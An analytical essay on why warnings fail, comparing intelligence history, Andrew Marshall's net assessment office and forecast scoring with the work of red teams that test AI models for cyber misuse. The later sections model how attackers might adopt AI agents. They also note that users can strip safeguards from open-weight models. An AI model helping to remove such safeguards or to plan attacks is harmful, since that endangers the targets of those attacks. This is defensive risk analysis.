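Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence had seen their forces massing, but it assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the weapons to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the concept". Analysts who accepted it could explain the Egyptian build-up as an exercise.

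Israel had also had a false alarm that year. Betts noted that its commanders rated the chance of war higher in May than in October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the danger in May seriously, and Israel carried out a costly partial mobilisation, but no attack came. Elazar reportedly complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers who had thought war unlikely. Betts's source was a private communication from another scholar, Michael Handel, so it is weak evidence of what happened inside the high command. But it does explain why Elazar, who was right in October, failed to persuade his colleagues.

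Scholars call this the cry-wolf effect, in which each false alarm makes people less willing to believe the next one. In this case it helped the analysts whose next assessment would be wrong. Israel's preparations in May might also have discouraged an attack. If an enemy cancels an attack because it has lost the advantage of surprise, the people who predicted the attack look foolish, and their warning is hard to tell apart from a false alarm.

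Israel's leaders had other reasons to wait in October. Mobilising could have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war and would have hurt the Israeli economy, because the army depended on reservists with civilian jobs. Full mobilisation began only on the morning of the attack.

False alarms are a poor reason to stop acting on warnings. Suppose mobilising costs 1 unit and saves 50 if an attack comes. Mobilising is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 2% (1/50). A country that receives ten warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, should act on all of them. It will spend 10 units and can expect to save 50, even though about nine of the warnings will be false alarms.

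The official deciding whether to act on a warning may have different incentives from the country's. A former US intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, argues that someone who acts on a mistaken warning faces visible personal consequences, while many people share the blame for ignoring a correct one. Suppose the official loses 1 unit of reputation for a false alarm and 2 for a missed attack. Acting is then better for the official only if the chance of an attack is above one in three. If the chance is between 2% and 33%, acting would benefit the country, but the official has a personal reason not to.

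The 1973 case doesn't fit Betts's view perfectly. Gomez counts it as an error of analysis, because Israeli and American agencies both judged that an attack would not come, so leaders who trusted them were following expert advice. Betts might reply, as he argued in 1978, that analysis and decision influence each other, but this makes it harder to blame the leaders alone.

### Dahl's reply

The political scientist and former naval intelligence officer Erik Dahl argues in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that warning does prevent attacks when the intelligence is precise, pointing to a particular attack and not just a general danger, and the decision-maker is willing to listen. He compared cases where warning failed with cases where it worked, including a long list of failed plots against American targets. Studies that look only at successful surprise attacks cannot show what was different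 when warning worked.

His best example is the Battle of Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers could read part of Japan's naval code. According to War on the Rocks' *The Battle of Midway*, the intelligence officer Edwin Layton told Admiral Chester Nimitz that Japanese carriers would probably attack from the north-west on the morning of 4 June, and could be sighted about 175 miles from Midway at around seven o'clock. Nimitz risked three scarce carriers on this advice. As the first sightings came in, he told Layton that his forecast was only "five minutes, five degrees, and five miles out".

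*Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) stresses how far Nimitz trusted his analyst. Nimitz also had the authority to move the ships himself. A review of Dahl's book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* suggests that Dahl neglected such differences between the people who receive warnings, since military commanders are used to acting on uncertain information. Civilian officials may have less practice at this and may need other people's agreement before acting.

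Dahl's thesis also applies to terrorism. In 1993 the authorities stopped a plot to attack New York City after obtaining specific intelligence about it. Herman Reinhold points out in a review for Air University Press that officials accepted the threat was real after the World Trade Center bombing earlier that year. Nimitz was also willing to listen after Pearl Harbor. In both successes, a recent disaster had already made decision-makers receptive, much as real intrusions made the Pentagon act on the lessons of Eligible Receiver 97. Reinhold adds that Dahl barely considered how Israel's leaders received the intelligence they had in 1973, which would have been a good test of his theory.

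Warnings often cannot be precise. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* objects that the intelligence process is not designed to predict specific events, and that even a decision-maker who acts may choose the wrong response. This matters particularly for offensive units. The FAA's team could show exactly how to get a bomb onto an aircraft, but it could not provide a date or a suspect. A unit that tests an AI model has the same limit. Its findings may justify a repair, but they lack the kind of detail that persuaded Nimitz to act.

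### The 2022 warning about Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States gave an accurate and unusually public warning. The Biden administration believed the warning, but several other governments did not. Foreign Affairs' *Unpredictable Dictators* (2023) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, dismissed talk of an imminent invasion as "panic" in late January. On 8 February, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that Vladimir Putin would not start an escalation. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

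Receivers reacted differently to much the same message, which is good evidence for Betts's view. But Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, attributes much of the disbelief to earlier failures of American intelligence, namely the false claims about Iraqi weapons two decades before and Washington's surprise at how fast Kabul fell in 2021. A French insider said that officials there considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation". Accuracy can help a warner in the long run, because people remember past mistakes. An offensive unit with a good record might persuade officials who would ignore a unit with a poor one.

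Even governments that believed the warning held back. They had begun planning sanctions, but they imposed the heaviest ones and substantially increased weapons deliveries only after the invasion. One company moved staff out of danger before the war began, according to the *Cipher Brief* article, whose author ran the company's intelligence team at the time and was describing his own success. The company's decision was much easier than the governments'. It could move its people on its own authority and bring them back if nothing happened, whereas sanctions needed agreement between countries and would have hurt the economies that imposed them.

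### Where a warning breaks down

Ikani proposes judging each warning on three dimensions rather than classing it as a success or a failure. The analytical dimension is whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension is whether their warning reached people who could act. The political dimension is whether those people took it seriously and considered what to do. They can meet this standard and still reject the warning, provided they do so on its merits.

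Each dimension has five grades. Full success means nothing important went wrong. A near success involves small errors or delays, but decision-makers still have time and good options. The middle grade, moderate success or failure, covers incomplete or confusing warnings that lead to some action. In a significant failure, the warning is vague, late or largely disregarded. Complete failure means that no meaningful warning arrives in time, or that decision-makers cannot understand the warning they receive or agree on a response.

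Ikani graded three cases in this way:

| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| EU warning before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

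The American case shows how a correct finding can fail to prompt timely action. US agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers had got into the Democratic National Committee's computers. An FBI agent phoned the committee and asked for its cybersecurity team, but it had none, so the operator transferred him to a help desk. An employee who later spoke to him wrote a mild memo, partly because staff doubted that he worked for the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published thousands of its emails the following month.

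The Crimean warnings reached the right people. The EU's consulate in Crimea reported Russian troop movements, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their European colleagues directly. Some dismissed both ministers as hawks who always worried about Russia, and several countries depended on Russian energy. Britain's experience with Covid-19 is closer to red-teaming, because exercises in 2016 had shown that the country was unprepared for a severe pandemic, but it still planned for a disease that would behave like influenza.

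Ikani did not grade the FAA's red team, but its analysis of screening would score well on her scale. The lack of follow-up would count as a serious failure of process, which better testers could not have corrected. She calls the American warning about Ukraine a success because Washington understood and accepted it, even though the invasion went ahead.

Her typology helps to locate a failure, but the grades depend on judgements made after the event. The danger was real in all three of her cases and in most of the surprises that Betts studied. Nobody has a comparable list of warnings that leaders were right to ignore. Just before Russia moved into Crimea, only 14% of 905 international relations scholars surveyed thought an intervention was likely, so disbelief was not limited to politicians.

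People also disagree about how hard a warner should try to persuade. Proctor (2024) considers it part of the job to communicate warnings persuasively to people with the authority and responsibility to act. Gomez worries that analysts who try to persuade policymakers come close to advocating a policy, and points out that policymakers are entitled to disregard them.

By Dzakovic's account, he wrote to the head of the FAA in 1998 and received no acknowledgement. He and a former colleague then approached the inspector general's office, congressional auditors and members of the committees that oversaw aviation security. The auditors were extremely concerned, he said, but told him they had no authority to act.

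## The case for net assessment: a capability is not yet a threat

Betts and Dahl disagree about why leaders ignore warnings. Advocates of net assessment object to the warnings themselves, because many describe only one side. When an offensive unit reports that an AI model can break into a company's network, it has measured only the attacker's tools. The danger also depends on who wants to attack, what they can afford, how they usually work and how quickly defenders adapt. A new capability may change very little if nobody with a motive finds it worth using, but it may change a great deal if it removes the one obstacle holding back a large group of criminals.

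### How Andrew Marshall's office worked

Net assessment took its modern form in the US Department of Defense, where Andrew Marshall headed the Office of Net Assessment from October 1973 until January 2015. Marshall, an economist by training, had previously studied the US-Soviet nuclear balance at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and then joined the staff of the National Security Council.

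According to *Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006), "net" means what it does in "net profit". A net assessor sets one side's actions against the other's, much as a business subtracts its costs from its revenues. Governments don't do this automatically. In the United States, the intelligence agencies studied Soviet forces while the armed services studied their own, and each guarded its information.

Marshall set out his method in a series of 1973 memos, which *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) quotes at length. He wanted assessors to tell senior officials whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting better or worse, and what was causing it. They were to diagnose problems and opportunities and leave recommendations to others. This rule is useful because an office that has recommended a new weapon has a reason to keep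 finding the threat that justifies it.

Assessors reached the diagnosis by directly comparing the two sides' training, supply, costs and doctrine (how a military plans to use what it has), as well as their weapons. Marshall's favourite evidence came from cases like France in 1940. Counting soldiers and equipment would have suggested a stalemate, but Germany won quickly because it had found a better way to use its tanks and aircraft. Two criminal groups with access to the same AI model could differ just as much in how well they use it.

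Marshall's office also used scenarios that typically ran 20 to 25 years ahead, because changes that look trivial from one year to the next can add up. Bracken gives the example of China, which had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 twenty years later. The office tested its scenarios in war games with a team on each side. Skypek explains that this helped guard against mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do.

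Finally, assessors studied how large organisations behave. Bracken argues that competition for money among design bureaus, in which those with political influence got more than their share, explains much of the Soviet arsenal better than a plan to target American weaknesses does. Similarly, an intelligence service might be slow to use AI because its managers distrust it, even when tests show that it works.

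### The missile gap

The best-known American error about Soviet nuclear forces came from treating a capability as if it were already a deployed force. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October used a version of the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nobody could reasonably doubt the capability, but American officials didn't know how many of these missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, and they had very little direct evidence.

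Where they lacked evidence, they relied largely on judgements about what Soviet industry could produce. In August 1958 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged, in a National Intelligence Estimate, that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961, or by 1962 at the latest. The feared Soviet lead became known as the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

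| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |
| Actual number in September 1961 | About 4 launchers |

Photographs did most to correct the estimates. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, which ended the flights. From August 1960, Corona satellites photographed much larger areas, and by the summer of 1961 analysts had looked at most of the places where they expected to find missile bases and had found hardly any. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who was spying for Britain and the United States, also reported that the missile force was small.

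The Soviet Union had good reasons to build so few intercontinental missiles. Its first model was enormous and took hours to prepare for launch, so its leaders chose to wait for a better one. Meanwhile, they deployed many shorter-range missiles that could hit Europe. An assessor who had asked what the intercontinental missile cost, how well it would survive an attack and what else the Soviet military wanted might have doubted that anyone would order 500.

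Comparing the two sides would not have been enough, though. Skypek describes how the Net Evaluation Subcommittee gave President Eisenhower a yearly evaluation of a possible nuclear war between the two countries throughout these years. Its work could be only as good as the intelligence it received. RAND's analysts had made a similar mistake about bombers earlier in the 1950s. Bracken says they overestimated the Soviet threat because nobody had told them that the bombers' engines were unreliable and that few of the aircraft could reach the United States. The handful of intelligence officers who knew this could not discuss it.

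The comparison with AI models is imperfect. A state has to build and pay for each missile, but thousands of people can use an AI model within days of its public release, so the gap between capability and use may be much shorter. Some gap remains because attackers still have to choose to use the model and learn how to fit it into their work.

### What the office got right and wrong

One of Marshall's longest arguments was about what share of its economy the Soviet Union spent on its military. In the early 1970s the CIA estimated this defence burden at about 6–8% of gross national product, which Marshall thought was much too low. In 1976 the agency raised its estimate to 11–13%. This dispute was separate from the one that year over Team B, a panel of outsiders who challenged the agency's view of Soviet intentions.

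The CIA had concluded that Soviet arms factories were far less efficient than it had assumed, so the same weapons were costing the country about twice as much as previously estimated. The revision did not change the count of tanks and missiles, but it changed the long-term outlook, because a rival that strains its economy to keep up is in a weaker position than one that can easily afford its forces.

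Marshall kept arguing that the figure was too low, partly because it left out costs such as civil defence and support for allied governments. By the late 1980s the CIA's estimate was about 15–17%. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev put it at 18% of national income, a narrower measure than gross national product, so the burden looks larger. Marshall was right that the early estimates were too low, but nobody can say how accurate his own higher estimates were, because Soviet planners set prices and there was no reliable way to value what the military used.

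The office's most famous product is its 1992 assessment of what Soviet writers called a military-technical revolution. They believed precision weapons, long-range sensors and computers were about to transform war. Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer on his staff, to find out whether they were right. Krepinevich (2002) published the assessment as *The Military-Technical Revolution*.

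Krepinevich concluded that a revolution had begun, but that completing it would require militaries to develop new ways of fighting and reorganise to use them, as well as adopt new technology. He compared 1992 to the early 1920s, when armies had tanks and aircraft but had not yet worked out how to use them.

He was right about the importance of precision weapons. About 8% of the munitions used in the 1991 Gulf War air campaign were guided, compared with about 65% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Watts, 2011, *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*). Krepinevich also imagined a "streetfighter" state that would avoid fighting the United States directly and rely on terrorism, insurgency and hiding its forces among civilians. American troops later faced some of these methods in Iraq and Afghanistan, though mostly from insurgents rather than a state.

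His forecast of who would compete was less accurate. He put Germany and Japan in the group with the resources to compete immediately. The next group, which might start competing in about ten years, included China, India, Israel and possibly Brazil. Neither Germany nor Japan became a military rival, but China, Watts reports, was testing a ballistic missile designed to hit American aircraft carriers by 2010. In Krepinevich's defence, he ranked these countries by resources and noted elsewhere that America's rich allies had little incentive to compete. His timing for China was also reasonable.

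The office expected rivals to catch up faster than they did. Its war games in the 1990s commonly assumed that both sides would have long-range precision weapons, but Watts describes the next two decades as largely a period of American monopoly. As with the missile gap, the technology was available to others well before they deployed it.

Even people close to the office disagreed about how far the revolution had gone. At a workshop in 2009, one participant argued that the United States had reached the equivalent of the early 1960s, and others pointed to its heavy use of guided bombs. Marshall insisted it had not yet reached 1930, because it had never fought an enemy with similar weapons. They had the same facts but different ideas of what counted as progress. A forecast like this is very hard to score because the people who made it never said in advance what would prove it wrong.

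### Secrecy and the 2025 closure

Critics' more basic objection is that outsiders can't check most of the office's work. By one count, only one of about 25 net assessments from Marshall's time had been declassified by 2016. The political scientist Michael Desch has complained that an admiring biography of Marshall did not address his faults. Much of the public case for the office also comes from people who worked there, including Krepinevich and Watts.

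The 1992 assessment is a poor basis for judging the office's other assessments. In his foreword to the published version, Marshall wrote that it had "held up well over time" but was not typical. It used very little classified information and drew on many panels of experts instead of one person or a small group. The public may also know about it partly because it turned out well.

Insiders seem to have seen weaknesses too, judging by the few other documents available. In a memo released by the Department of Defense (1974), a reader of an early naval net assessment agreed with its message but called its measures "still rather crude". The reader warned that anyone with moderate knowledge of the subject could partly discredit them.

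On 13 March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to close the office, reassign its staff and cancel its research contracts. He also asked for a plan, due within 30 days, to rebuild it in line with his priorities (Breaking Defense, 2025). The savings were small, as the office reportedly cost $10 million to $20 million a year out of a Pentagon budget of about $850 billion (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025).

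Senator Chuck Grassley had called the office wasteful and ineffective, according to The Independent. Krepinevich defended it in a 2025 article on the website of the think tank CNAS and credited it with foreseeing the challenge from China. Bracken makes a similar claim about the office's studies of Asia in the 1980s. Both may be right, but the 1992 assessment ranked China below two countries that never became rivals, and most of the studies that could show whether they are right are secret. Hegseth restored the office in October 2025 with a smaller budget and a lower status.

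### Three attackers and two defenders

Analysts can apply the same method to AI misuse on a much shorter timescale. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security*, Fabian (2026), the head of Google's red teams, argues that different attackers will adopt AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, at different rates. Groups that attack on a large scale, such as ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, care most about speed and volume, so they can tolerate an agent that makes mistakes. Attackers who pursue a few carefully chosen targets are more hesitant, because an unpredictable agent might alert the defenders and expose expensive tools or access that took a long time to gain.

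Fabian also expects less skilled attackers to benefit, because AI gives them methods once limited to elite groups. These include attacks using zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about.

The table compares a state intelligence service, a ransomware group and a lone novice. The well-patched defender installs security updates within days, and the poorly patched one takes months. The differences in adoption are based on Fabian's argument, and the rest of the table is inference.

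| Attacker | Gain against a poorly patched defender | Gain against a well-patched defender | What still limits the attacker | Indicator of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State service | Small, since it could already get in | Moderate, if agents help it find zero-days | Fear of exposing rare tools and access | Agents appear in quiet, long-running intrusions |
| Ransomware group | Large, since it can attack many victims at once | Small for each target, but it can try many more | Time spent negotiating and laundering money | Each group has more victims, and less time passes between entry and damage |
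| Lone novice | Large, since AI replaces missing expertise | Small, unless the novice obtains a zero-day | Poor concealment and trouble getting paid | First-time offenders use methods once confined to elite groups |

A test result alone can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a state service values a successful operation at 10 units and exposure at −20 units, because exposure would lose it a tool that took years to develop. Its own staff succeed 40% of the time and are exposed 5% of the time. With AI agents, they would succeed 50% of the time but be exposed 20% of the time. The expected value of an operation is then 3 units without agents (0.40 × 10 − 0.05 × 20) and 1 unit with them (0.50 × 10 − 0.20 × 20), so the service does better without the agents even though they raise its success rate.

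If AI made replacement tools cheap and reduced the loss from exposure to 2 units, an operation would be worth 3.9 units without agents and 4.6 with them, so the service should switch to agents. Switching is worthwhile whenever the loss from exposure is below about 6.7 units. An offensive unit testing the agents would report the same improvement, from 40% to 50%, in both cases. Fabian expects custom attack tools to become cheap and thinks attackers may worry less about losing them. If he is right, the hesitation he describes may not last long.

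For the ransomware group, the main limit is labour. Suppose its staff can attempt 20 intrusions a month against poorly patched companies and succeed in 20% of them, for 4 victims. Agents make 200 attempts and, being clumsier, succeed in only 15%, for 30 victims. But if the group can negotiate with only 10 victims a month, its income rises by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 7.5, at least until it automates the negotiations too. A test of success rates would show a decline, even though the group would gain from using agents.

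Novices gain the most relative to what they could do before. A single novice will usually do less damage than an organised group, but there are far more potential novice attackers than ransomware gangs. The number of novice attackers depends partly on which models they can get. Fabian expected open-weight models to match the hacking abilities of the frontier models of August 2026 within 6 to 12 months, and users can remove their safeguards. An assessor would therefore track the best freely available model as well as the best model overall.

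Defenders' habits matter just as much, because the same capability can affect two companies differently. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw, and AI cuts this to 3. A company that installs the update in 2 days is safe from that flaw either way, but one that takes 60 days is now exposed for 57 days instead of 30, nearly twice as long.

Patching, however, does nothing against zero-days, and Fabian warns that agents can also exploit weak passwords and excessive access rights. Once inside a network, agents may finish an attack before a human analyst has read the alert. But defenders know their own networks and can use the same AI tools to find weaknesses first. A useful indicator would be whether the time defenders take to fix flaws and respond to alerts is falling as quickly as the time attackers need.

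### The reply from supporters of offensive units

Supporters of offensive units can object that net assessment is too slow for AI. In the 1970s, Marshall's staff noticed Soviet writings on a coming revolution, but Krepinevich didn't formally begin his assessment until August 1991. He circulated it 11 months later and finished a fuller version in 1993. If Fabian's forecast is right, an assessment that takes 11 months could be finished after criminals have free access to a model as capable as the one it describes. OpenAI, by contrast, warned about Astra within days of testing it.

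Net assessment also took a long time to establish. In the early 1970s, the National Security Council's *Program for National Net Assessment* described bureaucratic obstacles and suggested giving up on national assessments at the Council if an organised effort did not begin within a couple of months. An office that compares attackers with defenders needs information from both, and neither may want to share it. Skypek notes that the armed services were not always eager to give civilians assessments critical of their readiness. Companies have similar reasons to hide how slowly they install updates.

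Their better argument is that an assessment needs facts that only tests can provide. In the example of the state service, someone has to measure how often the agents succeed. If the true figure were 80% and not 50%, an operation with agents would be worth 4 units even when exposure means a loss of 20, and the service would adopt them immediately. An assessor relying on the lower figure would reassure officials just as the service began using agents. RAND's analysts made much the same mistake in the other direction. They reasoned carefully about bombers but overestimated the threat because they lacked the crucial fact about the bombers' engines.

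Judgements about motive can also go out of date faster than measurements of capability. An intelligence service that avoids AI agents this year may change its mind after one success by a rival. This is a good reason for developers to follow the cautious rule that Shevlane and colleagues proposed and assume that someone will misuse a dangerous model. But the rule is meant for deciding whether to release a model. It doesn't help a government choose between spending its limited money on protecting hospitals with old software and on protecting a few military networks from foreign spies.

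A net assessment does not have to take a year. According to Bracken, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that his institute had the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When challenged, Kahn said that he had put two junior people on the question for a couple of days, and that this was more thought than the whole Department of Defense had given it. A short comparison of likely attackers and their targets, published alongside test results and revised as evidence comes in, could be useful even if it is rough.

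Fabian's own proposal would bring the two approaches closer together. He wants red teams to build AI agents that copy the tools and techniques of real attackers, so that companies can practise defending against these agents. To do this well, a red team would have to know which attackers are using agents and how. Fabian wrote in August 2026 that there was still little concrete intelligence about what attackers were building.

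## How to score a warning

Red teams and net assessors can be persuasive and still be wrong. Finding out how often a unit is right requires comparing its warnings with what happened afterwards, and many warnings are too vague for that. For example, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) graded predictions from the 1990s. It praised the predictions in Krepinevich's 1992 assessment but did not grade them because he had not given a date.

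A scorable warning needs a defined event, a deadline, a probability and a judge. "AI will make cyber crime worse" has none of these. "There is a 30% chance that, by the end of 2027, a government cyber agency will confirm that criminals used an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers" has the first three, and can be scored once the unit names someone independent to decide whether the agency's statement counts.

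If a warning has no deadline, the forecaster can always say the event is still coming. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) list this among the usual defences forecasters give when their predictions seem to have failed, along with the claim that the event almost happened. They also note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%.

Vague wording can do damage. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly took this to mean better than 30% (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). The general who wrote the report later thought his wording had contributed to the disaster.

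### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts deal with this problem by using a fixed list of terms called the probability yardstick. The list appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets professional standards for these analysts.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
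| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. Analysts also give each key judgement a confidence rating of high, moderate or low. The rating describes how solid the evidence and reasoning are, not how likely the event is. An offensive unit that had only three days to test a model might judge an attack unlikely, but with low confidence.

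The NCSC already uses the yardstick for AI misuse. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, called fully automated, advanced cyber attacks "unlikely to 2027". A judge can read "unlikely" as roughly 30%, but would still have to decide what counts as advanced and whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2027. The next section compares this forecast with events.

A short list of terms also loses information. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which researchers rounded more than 750,000 forecasts from a US forecasting competition to seven categories like those American analysts use. Average error rose by only 0.5% for untrained people working alone, but by 6.1% for the best forecasters, who had been making meaningful finer distinctions. A unit could avoid this loss by publishing a number next to the word.

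For catastrophic misuse, the scale loses the most information at the low end. "Remote chance" covers both a one-in-20 risk and a one-in-a-million risk, and a government should respond to these very differently.

### The Brier score, calibration and discrimination

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts:

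Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers use a version that runs from 0 to 2, and their scores are halved below to match this one.

Suppose a unit calls an attack unlikely and the judge reads this as 30%. The unit scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the attack happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. The poor score of 0.49 doesn't prove that the unit made a mistake, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. A unit's forecasting skill can only be judged by its average score over many forecasts.

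The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true probability of an event is p, a forecaster who says f can expect to score:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so nobody can reduce it. The second term is zero only when the forecaster states the true probability. A unit that believes the risk is 30% but says 60% to get attention worsens its expected score from 0.21 to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when, as here, stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

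A forecaster can do badly in two ways, and they call for different remedies. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a unit is well calibrated, about 30% of the events to which it gives a 30% chance will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. To separate them, an assessor groups the forecasts by stated probability and calculates:

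Brier score = ō(1 − ō) − D + C

D = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

C = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)²

The term ō is the share of all forecast events that happened. In each group k, nₖ is the number of forecasts, fₖ is the stated probability and ōₖ is the share of events that happened. D measures discrimination, so higher is better, while C measures calibration error, so lower is better.

Imagine 100 possible attacks, of which 40 happen. A unit that gives every attack a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it cannot tell a defender which attacks to prepare for. It scores 0.24. A better unit gives a 70% chance to 50 of the attacks, of which 35 happen, and a 10% chance to the other 50, of which 5 happen. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.15 because it discriminates between likely and unlikely attacks. An alarmist unit that sorted the attacks the same way but gave them chances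 of 90% and 30% would score 0.19. A reader who knew about this bias could correct it by subtracting 20 percentage points from each forecast.

Scoring warnings this way takes many forecasts. A well-calibrated unit that issues 20 warnings, each giving a 70% chance, should expect 14 of the events to happen, but the number could easily be anywhere from 10 to 18 by luck.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

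Officials often have to choose between acting and not acting, so a unit may simply warn or stay silent. A warning is a hit if the event happens, and an event that happens without a warning is a miss. A warning is a false alarm if the event would not have happened even if nobody had acted.

A unit can reduce its misses by warning more often, without getting better at forecasting. Suppose it studies 100 capabilities, and criminals later use 10 of them. The table shows its results if it warns only about the capabilities it considers most likely to be used, and then if it lowers its threshold.

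| The unit warns when it thinks the chance of use is at least | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 0% (it always warns) | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The unit has the same knowledge in every row. Anyone who counted only misses would prefer the unit that always warns. The best threshold depends on the downsides of acting on a warning, which the people who receive it should judge.

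Tornado warnings show this trade-off clearly because no warning can stop a tornado. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers American warnings from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about in advance rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011. In 2012 the National Weather Service shortened its default warnings, and forecasters apparently began trying harder to avoid false alarms. False alarms fell, but by 2016 forecasters were giving advance warning of only 50% of tornadoes.

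The same records show how a loose definition of success can make a warning service look better than it is. Until October 2007, the National Weather Service counted a warning as a success even if the tornado was already on the ground. Brooks and Correia point out that a service could have achieved a perfect detection rate by issuing every warning after the tornado had formed. An offensive unit would inflate its score in the same way if it took credit for warning about a kind of attack that criminals had already tried.

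People tend to judge forecasters after a disaster, by whether they predicted it. This favours pessimists. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" whose forecasts were always far too high. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was about ten times the ideal forecaster's (6.96 against 0.67). But over the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller (1.61 against 2.12).

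Forecasters can also be punished for missing a disaster that nobody could have predicted with confidence. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The scientists won their final appeal in 2015. Lerch and colleagues recommend against selecting cases by outcome. For an offensive unit, this means the judge should score every warning, including forgotten warnings about attacks that never happened.

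### Why rare events defeat outcome scoring

The attacks that governments worry about most are rare, and for these even a perfect record of outcomes reveals very little. Suppose the true risk of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year. A forecaster who says 1% can expect a Brier score of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The formula for the expected score gives the penalty for saying anything else:

| Forecast | Expected penalty |
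|---|---|
| 2% | (0.02 − 0.01)² = 0.0001 |
| 0.5% | (0.005 − 0.01)² = 0.000025 |
| 0% | (0 − 0.01)² = 0.0001 |

If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, a forecaster who says 2% and one who says 0% can expect the same penalty. In practice, the one who says 0% will probably look better, because there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that no attack will happen in ten years, and each year without an attack gives that forecaster a perfect score.

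These differences are far too small to detect. In any one year, luck moves the gap between the 1% and 2% forecasters' scores by about 20 times the gap's average size. The average gap would be twice as large as its margin of error only after about 1,600 independent years, or about 6,300 for forecasts of 1% and 0.5%.

Other scoring rules don't help much, because there are too few events to score. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so anyone who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty. This discourages false certainty, but telling 1% from 2% would still take about 2,000 years.

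### What to score instead

A unit can forecast the steps that lead to an attack, which happen sooner and more often than the attack itself. An attack may require a capable model to become freely available, a criminal group to start using it, and the group to get past its victim's defences. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 20% and 10%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, the overall risk is 1%. A judge needs far fewer cases to check a 50% forecast than a 1% forecast.

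Some useful forecasts of this kind already exist. Fabian's prediction of when open-weight models would catch up with frontier models at hacking needs only a named test and a judge before it can be scored. But a unit that forecasts models' abilities well may still be poor at forecasting what criminals will do with them.

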